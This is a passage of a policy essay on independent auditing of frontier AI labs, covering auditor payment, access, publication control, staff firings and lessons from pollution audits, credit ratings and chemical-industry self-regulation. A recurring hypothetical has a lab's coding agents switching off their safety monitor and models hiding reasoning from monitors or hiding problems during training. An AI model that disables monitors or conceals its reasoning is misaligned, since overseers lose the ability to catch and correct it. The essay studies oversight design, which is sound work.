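Executives at two commercial audit firms have complained that the accord has no rules for auditors. Desai, who runs Schellman, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was reviewing. Another might agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent review of their work. Reports would also have to state what the assessor left out.

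The other critic is Patrick Sullivan, vice-president for strategy and innovation at A-LIGN (A-LIGN, *Patrick Sullivan*). In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

Both firms sell audits of this general kind. Strict accreditation rules would suit established firms and might shut out a small research group that understood the models better. Desai herself says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither can automatically assess everything.

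Their complaint is still convincing, and it weakens the case for voluntary standards more than they seem to intend. A lab can easily compare two auditors' fees, but its customers can't easily compare the quality of their work, so the cheaper and more lenient auditor has an advantage. The experiment is also less informative if every company runs it differently, because six companies with six auditors and six definitions of "independent" would produce reports that nobody could compare. The signatories could fix much of this themselves by agreeing on a common report format and a short list of disqualifying conflicts before they hire anyone, but they have less than four weeks to do so.

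### How Underwriters Laboratories' standards became binding

Supporters of voluntary standards can point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a good precedent. In 1893 insurers were worried about fires at the Chicago World's Fair, which had a lot of new electric wiring, and an engineer called William Merrill went there to inspect it. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with backing from the insurers, who had reason to want honest tests because they paid for fire damage. The laboratory, which became UL in 1901, tested materials and devices, wrote standards for them, and let manufacturers label the products that passed.

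The standards acquired legal force gradually. The National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, was also a private document, but cities and states adopted it as law. Their inspectors had to approve electrical equipment and couldn't test every lamp themselves, so they relied on a laboratory's label. Later editions of the code required many products to carry such a label.

After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, federal rules required employers to use approved electrical equipment, and at first the rules named UL and one other laboratory. A rival laboratory challenged this arrangement, and in 1988 the government began to recognise any laboratory that met its criteria. This system of accrediting private testers is close to what California plans for AI auditors. But the federal requirement came more than 75 years after Merrill's first tests.

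Some of the conditions that made this possible also exist in AI. Large business customers worry about faulty products, at least one insurer has written a standard, and Illinois and California have laws that a private standard could attach to.

One voluntary AI practice has already become law, much faster than happened with electrical goods. Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, and other labs followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. California made them compulsory for large developers in a law signed in September 2025. This is probably the best evidence for starting with voluntary standards, because legislators had real examples to work from.

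But AI lacks the condition that mattered most, which was frequent losses. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them and charge accordingly. AI catastrophes are rare or haven't happened yet, so insurers lack the record they need to calculate a premium. They may prefer to exclude the risk from their policies, which would leave them no reason to demand an audit. Much of the loss from a pandemic or a large cyberattack would also fall on people whom no AI insurer covers.

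AI models also differ from lamps in that a lab can change a model's safeguards overnight. A manufacturer that sold a UL-certified lamp was supposed to keep making the same lamp, and UL sent inspectors to factories to check. UL's founders also lost money when its tests were too lenient, whereas SAFA's founders would be the companies that make the models.

### The companies' record

AI companies had made safety promises at the White House before the accord. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments, which included letting outsiders test their models and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nine more companies joined later.

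In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was only 53%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have guarded their weights well without saying so, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but it does mean that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept it, which is the problem the accord's auditors are supposed to solve.

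These scores are out of date, because the companies have since released several generations of models. The closest recent equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which grades companies on their safety practices overall, not just their promises. Of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only Google DeepMind had a better grade in July 2026 than a year earlier, and it rose only from a C− to a C. The criteria may have changed between editions, but the grades show little sign of steady voluntary improvement.

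In the best known reversal, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The company had made the promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy and removed it in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

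Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old promise with published safety goals and regular reports on risk. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It also said that government had been slow to act and that evaluations could not yet show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

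The point about evaluations supports starting with voluntary standards, since a rigid threshold isn't much use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the point about competitors supports a law instead. Anthropic was the company most publicly committed to pausing, and it concluded that it couldn't sensibly keep such a demanding promise when its rivals hadn't made it. A law that applied to all of them would remove that reason. The reversal also shows that when companies can revise standards quickly, they can weaken them just as quickly. California's law requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks and give reasons, but it doesn't stop them from lowering their standards.

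Anthropic dropped its promise, but nine months later it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks anyway. Meta delayed Muse without having promised to. Zuckerberg is therefore right that companies sometimes hold back voluntarily, but Anthropic's promise would have been a poor guide to what the company did. The accord's signatories have made promises of the same kind, and 31 December is the first date on which anyone can check them.

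## Whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it

The White House accord's signatories must hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors will have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Many auditors resist that temptation because they are honest or have a reputation to protect. But there is good evidence from outside AI, the best of it from factories in western India, that the way a company hires and pays its auditor changes what the auditor reports.

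### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required many of its dirtier plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

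The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had respectable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

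The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random and made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
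- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors. The auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the back-checks. In 29% of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked odd.

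Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which brought the share of false compliance reports down to about 6%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit.

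### What the experiment can't show about AI

The four changes were introduced together, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could have bribed the auditor on top of the official fee. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors could still have won work by being known as lenient. Auditors who were paid too little would have kept skipping measurements. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI scheme that copies only the central fund would work as well.

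Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI test results are harder to check than pollution readings. A second technician can check a sulphur dioxide reading by measuring the same chimney again. In the invented lab, coding agents switched off their monitor in six of 200 runs. If the true rate is 3%, chance alone would usually give an honest auditor who repeated those 200 runs anywhere between two and 11 failures. A back-check would need many more runs to catch an auditor who had slightly understated the rate, and a second assessor would probably design the test differently.

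A lenient auditor would also have an excuse, because evaluation science is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that results vary for more reasons as assessors move from single models to groups of agents. The auditor could use any of these reasons to explain why its results were more favourable to its client than another assessor's.

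A planted fault might work better than a back-check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and then sees whether the auditor reports it. In AI, the organisation that supervises auditors could give them a model deliberately trained to disable its monitor, without telling them. An auditor who missed the fault would have to explain why. This would need the lab's help, and it would only test for faults that someone had already imagined.

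The experiment also didn't test whether companies would volunteer for such a system. The law already required the plants to have audits, the regulator assigned their auditors, and a plant that filed no report risked closure. Even then, roughly three in ten plants in each group didn't file one in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. The result is therefore strong evidence for giving a compulsory audit system better incentives, but much weaker evidence for a voluntary system, in which a lab could refuse an assigned auditor it disliked.

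### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit ratings offer a closer look at the effect of payment alone. A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of company bonds until July 1974, when it began charging the issuers, the companies that sold the bonds. Its rival Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970.

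Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout. S&P's ratings also rose only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

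The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, but it cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. This could have happened without anyone falsifying anything, because an analyst who hesitated between two grades may just have started choosing the higher one more often. A conflict of interest at an AI auditor would probably look more like this than like the invented readings in Gujarat, and it would be harder to prove.

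However, a higher rating isn't always less accurate. An issuer that pays for a rating may also show the agency its internal accounts, and these may justify a higher rating. Labs might likewise show more to an auditor they had hired than to one they hadn't. Any reform that stops labs from choosing their auditors therefore has to secure access some other way, or the auditors could be more independent but know less.

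Having someone other than the audited company pay can move the conflict of interest instead of removing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors lean towards what those investors want, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. An AI auditor funded by campaigners for a pause in AI development might be too harsh, just as one funded by the labs might be too lenient. In both cases, outsiders need to see enough of the evidence to notice the bias.

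### Who pays AI evaluators

Of the current assessors, METR is the least financially dependent on the labs. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for its evaluation work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens (credit for running them). OpenAI also did not pay METR for its Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC (2026). METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

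That is a lot of money for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deep, continuing audit of one lab would cost several million dollars a year, so METR could probably afford a few for now. But donors can lose interest, and some may own shares in a lab. Assessors ought to publish their donors' financial interests as well as their clients' names.

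The other three assessors in OpenAI's November agreements have more varied backing. Transluce is a nonprofit, and Apollo started out on charitable grants. Goodfire is a venture-backed company, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, took part in its April 2025 funding round. ITPro describes the access all four will get and the work they will do, but does not report whether OpenAI is paying them. OpenAI and the assessors could easily state in each report any fee and what share of the assessor's income it represents.

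Anthropic has been more open about money, but its arrangement is more awkward. Amodei promised in September to embed outside evaluators at the company, and Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture plainly has such business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025.

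Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's books. There is no sign that Accenture, which owns Faculty, has done anything wrong, but if Faculty found that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, the finding would hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

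Anthropic admits that the arrangement isn't ideal. It said on its blog that the work was too urgent to wait, that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". That plan seems reasonable, but the temporary arrangement could become the normal one, because the accord doesn't define independence and other labs could hire their own business partners as auditors by the end of the month.

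### Who controls access and publication

An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the company it assesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor that published an unfavourable report would lose business. METR has no business of that kind to lose, but it can't do its work without access, and a lab could invite a more lenient assessor next time. However, OpenAI invited METR back in November, less than three months after METR published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack. That is encouraging, although OpenAI was under heavy political pressure at the time and would have looked bad if it had chosen anyone else.

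Access is improving. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories. One is model architecture, a model's internal design, which Anthropic says is too likely to leak.

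This exception could matter because many monitors work by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works through a problem. Some newer designs may do more of that reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. If the invented lab moved its coding agents to such a design, an auditor who knew nothing about the architecture might test the monitor, find that it worked and not realise how little of the reasoning it could now read.

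Under its November agreements, OpenAI offers assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved at different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, both centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). An assessor that watches a training run can catch problems that disappear, or that the model learns to hide, before release.

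Publication terms vary between jobs, even for the same assessor. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public version, but they had no editorial control, according to METR. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff, however, had to approve METR's June evaluation. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also worked inside OpenAI for a pilot. Afterwards, in October, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

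An opinion piece in Financial Express notes that Amodei wants evaluators to publish their key findings without editorial control and that OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. Both companies could honour this and still keep readers from learning how serious a finding is. Suppose the invented lab lets its auditor write that the monitor "sometimes fails" but removes the figure of six in 200 as confidential. The auditor would still control the wording, but readers couldn't tell whether the monitor fails 3% of the time or 30%.

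The same piece sensibly suggests that the company could correct errors and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public report would still contain the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement. A lab and an auditor could already agree to this by contract. They would have to appoint the reviewer together, as the two sides in an arbitration do, because a reviewer chosen by the lab would be no improvement.

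### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company and the researchers disagree about why they were fired.

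The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. In September, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the investigation to a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design is said to make its reasoning less visible to humans.

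In a public statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with outside evaluators.

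The researchers deny the leak and call the official reasons a pretext. Korbak says a manager or official told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He adds in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

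Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and disappearing messages to an outsider would worry most security teams. But many careful people use them, and OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to judge its case. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. One of Balesni's fears was that OpenAI might use the affair as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

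The firings could also discourage the remaining staff from speaking openly to auditors, regardless of who is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An engineer at the invented lab might know that agents have been switching off the monitor for weeks. If she can't tell which conversations with an auditor are allowed, her safest option is to answer only what she is asked.

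Changing who pays the auditor would not fix this. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help. Anthropic lets staff share anything outside a few listed categories, which seems much better than leaving them to guess. A lab could also promise not to discipline anyone for what they tell an auditor through an agreed channel. Illinois already protects safety staff who report dangers, but most of what an auditor needs comes from ordinary conversation. An employee who explains how a monitor works may not count as reporting anything.

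### Three ways to separate the auditor from its client

Licensing auditors, as Fathom proposes, only partly solves the problem of payment, because an auditor that could lose its licence would still have a reason to please the lab that pays it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the labs for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". But AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that labs would typically still choose and pay their verifiers under the licensing schemes.

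The table compares today's arrangements with three proposals that go further.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who could refuse | Does it work without a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract (Anthropic and Accenture) | The lab | The lab | Either side | Yes |
| Donations (METR) | Donors | The lab and the assessor, by agreement | The lab, by withholding access | Yes |
| Pooled fund | Labs jointly, perhaps with donors | The fund | A lab, by leaving the fund or withholding access | Yes, for labs that stay in |
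| Federal clearinghouse | Labs that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | A lab, by not opting in | No, though a private body could copy parts of it |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The lab, through its premiums | Mainly the insurer | An insurer, by refusing cover | No |

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, move them to another company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

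This is the easiest of the three to start, and the sums are more than enough for the audits that anyone now knows how to do. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, and SAFA could do it just as well. The weakness is that the lab would still control the assessor's access, even though the fund controlled the payment. A lab that disliked the fund's choice could delay access for months or stop contributing. The founders could make this harder by paying several years' contributions in advance and promising in writing to admit whichever qualified assessor the fund sends, and a company that refused to sign would at least have to explain why.

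The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with money from an industry fee. The memo is right that labs nearly always pick their private assessors, but it exaggerates in saying that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, since CAISI and AISI test models too. The proposal comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, because a neutral party would both handle the payments and assign the auditors.

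Unlike in Gujarat, the clearinghouse fee would be optional. Plants there couldn't decline their assigned auditor, whereas a lab could presumably stay out of the clearinghouse and hire whomever it liked. Congress could prevent this by making audits compulsory and accepting only those assigned by the clearinghouse. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is one reason it proposes that they oversee private auditors instead of doing all the work themselves. But a clearinghouse inside government could come under the same political pressure.

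Assignment also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of assessors and about five labs. A clearinghouse choosing an auditor for Anthropic would rule out Accenture because of the joint business, and perhaps Goodfire because of the investment. After excluding firms that lacked the right skills or were already busy, it might have only one or two left, and there would be little point in choosing at random. A private body could try neutral assignment now with willing labs, which would show how serious the shortage of auditors is.

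**Compulsory insurance.** The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring labs to carry liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own capital at risk. The lab would still pay, through its premiums, but the insurer would lose money when an inspection was too lenient. If the invented lab's agents broke into a hospital's network and the lab had to pay $200 million in damages, the insurer would bear much of the cost. It would therefore want to know beforehand whether the monitor worked, and if it didn't, could charge more or refuse cover until the lab repaired it.

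This proposal gets the auditor's motives right more directly than the other two, but it also depends the most on legislation. If insurance is voluntary, a lab that finds the inspections intrusive can go without it, and the leading companies are rich enough to pay for most ordinary accidents themselves. Koivula and Tlaie add that strong liability laws would have to come first, because an insurer has little reason to care about harm that the lab can't be made to pay for.

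The insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. With $1 billion of cover, it would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it might spend heavily on preventing common break-ins and very little on preventing a pandemic. If no insurer would offer cover, a lab could not operate legally, and Congress would face pressure to intervene. That happened with nuclear power in 1957, when Congress limited operators' liability and promised public money for losses beyond what private insurers would cover.

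An insurer also has no particular reason to publish what it finds. If it learned that the monitor fails in 3% of runs, it could raise the premium without telling the public or the other labs. A law that made insurance compulsory would be much more useful if it also required the insurer to send serious findings to a regulator.

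## Whether an industry body can discipline its own members

To discipline its members, an industry body has to catch them breaking the rules and impose penalties that outweigh what they gained. It also has to be willing to punish them, which is less likely when the members control it. Economists have modelled this problem, and two American industries have faced it. The chemical industry's self-regulation programme did little or nothing to cut pollution. The nuclear industry's programme is widely credited with making reactors safer, but it was backed by a powerful public regulator.

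### The arithmetic of getting caught

Suppose a firm gains 10 by hiding a defect, and keeps the 10 even if someone finds out. The industry body discovers the defect with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *P*, so hiding the defect costs the firm *p* × *P* on average. A firm that cares only about money will be honest only if *p* × *P* is at least 10. If the penalty is 50, the body has to catch at least one hidden defect in five, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the penalty is 5, hiding the defect pays even if the body catches it every time.

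Better access for auditors raises *p* but doesn't change *P*. Suppose the invented lab, whose coding agents switch off their monitor, would lose $10 million by delaying a release to fix the fault. An evaluator embedded in the lab might be almost certain to find it. But the largest fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, so if the fine were the only penalty, the lab would still do better to keep quiet. The lab might also lose customers and staff if the fault became public, which would add to *P*, but a confidential finding wouldn't cause those losses.

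### Why a body might choose to be lenient

The toy example leaves open who sets *p* and *P*. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005), the industry body sets both and aims only to make its members better off.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) models a client who hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. The client can't see how the investment turned out, so an agent whose investment does well can report that it did badly and keep the difference. To keep the agent honest, either the industry body can investigate and punish lies, or the client can promise the agent a large enough fee for reporting a good result that lying isn't worthwhile. If the body rarely investigates, clients have to pay the large fee. Agents can't undercut each other on it, because an agent on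 a lower fee would have a reason to lie.

Lenient enforcement therefore makes all the members richer, including the honest ones. A body that serves its members will investigate less often than customers would like, even if it is neither corrupt nor lazy. It still does some enforcement because some clients will take their money elsewhere if fees get too high.

The threat of government enforcement changes how often the body investigates its members. In the model, government knows less about the industry than the body does, so its investigations cost more. It sees how often the body investigates, then adds its own investigations if customers would benefit. Customers pay for these, and the expense drives some of them away, which also hurts the members. The body therefore investigates just enough to keep government out.

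Van Koten and Ortmann tested this in a laboratory, where some people played the industry body and others played the government. The table gives the payoffs from one version, in which an investigation cost the government four times as much as it cost the body.

| Share of complaints the body investigates | Members' gain without government | Customers' gain without government | Share government then investigates | Members' gain with government | Customers' gain with government |
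|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 7 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 13 | 0% | 11 | 13 |

In the game without a government, the industry body does best by investigating 32% of complaints, which gains its members 17. With a government watching, investigating 32% would gain them only 10, so the body does best by investigating 67%, which gains them 11. Customers then gain 13 instead of 7, even though the government hasn't investigated anyone. The players' choices supported these predictions.

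This only works if the government can see what the body does. A body that promised to investigate 67% of complaints could secretly investigate 32%, and its members would gain 17 for as long as the government believed the promise. A government that expected this would investigate complaints itself, and the body would then have no reason to do anything. The result would be the outcome in the top row, where members and customers are worse off than in the bottom row. Van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, finds that government may therefore have to oversee the body as well as its members. Another paper, *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, suggests that this oversight can be fairly light, though someone has to check that the body carries out the policy it has announced.

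If the model is right, SAFA will be about as strict as the labs think government would otherwise be. CAISI currently has little money and tests models only with the labs' permission, so the threat of it stepping in wouldn't worry the labs or push SAFA to be strict. Strengthening CAISI might make SAFA stricter even if CAISI never used its new powers.

The model leaves out some things that matter for AI. Its victims are customers, who know how often the body investigates and can go elsewhere. People who caught a disease designed with an AI model's help might never have used that AI model, so a body that served only its members would have even less reason to protect them. However, a body with an independent board might care about more than its members' income. The experiment also used players who could see all the payoffs, while real regulators have to guess them.

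An industry body can make customers less careful. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that a body's investigations can crowd out the penalties that clients impose on members with bad reputations. For example, a hospital that now asks a lab awkward questions about its AI agents might stop once the lab had a SAFA certificate. That would be fine if the certificate were a better check on the lab than the hospital's questions.

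### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had good reason to control each other after 1984, when a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The industry's own polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to adopt it.

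The programme had more than 100 management practices but no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

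In the toy example, this is a penalty close to zero. Some scholars still expected the programme to work because it brought companies together. An executive whose plants were the dirtiest might feel ashamed in front of competitors, or might learn from one of them how to clean the plants up. The association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen.

King and Lenox tested whether it did by studying 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Only around 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The emissions data came from reports that American plants must file with the government, not from the trade association. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant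 of its size in the same part of the industry.

The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known than the others, and to pollute more for their size. Once in the programme, they improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a typical yearly change in a firm's relative emissions. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made members better. It would be unfair to conclude that it made them worse, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms.

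King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the members' rate rose by only about two. This may be because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to non-members. King and Lenox worry that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen", since a careless company can point to its membership after an accident and say it followed accepted practice.

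The study has weaknesses. Its statistical models explain very little of the variation in how fast firms improved, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. They needed something that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company keener to join Responsible Care, but it wouldn't by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana.

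A study of 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. The method assumes that what a company such as Dow learns at one plant doesn't help it at another, which is debatable because engineers in the same company talk to each other. Even if membership had no effect, the programme failed at one of its main tasks, which was to reduce pollution.

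Responsible Care appears to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that joining reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Matching each member's plant to a similar non-member plant gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

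One likely reason the programme prevented accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members had a selfish reason to copy each other's safety methods, even without the threat of punishment. If that explanation is right, SAFA might do well at helping labs prevent model theft, since a lab has a great deal to lose from it. It would do worse at making a lab fix a fault that mainly endangers other people.

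### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required every member to be certified by accredited outside auditors, who had to inspect both headquarters and plants. Members had to renew the certificate every three years. Many people now propose a similar scheme for AI.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies compared plants owned by the industry body's members, before and after certification, with non-members' plants over the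 same period.

An early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests a reason. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but they didn't require a particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. The annual audit in Illinois could go wrong in the same way, because it checks labs against frameworks they largely write themselves.

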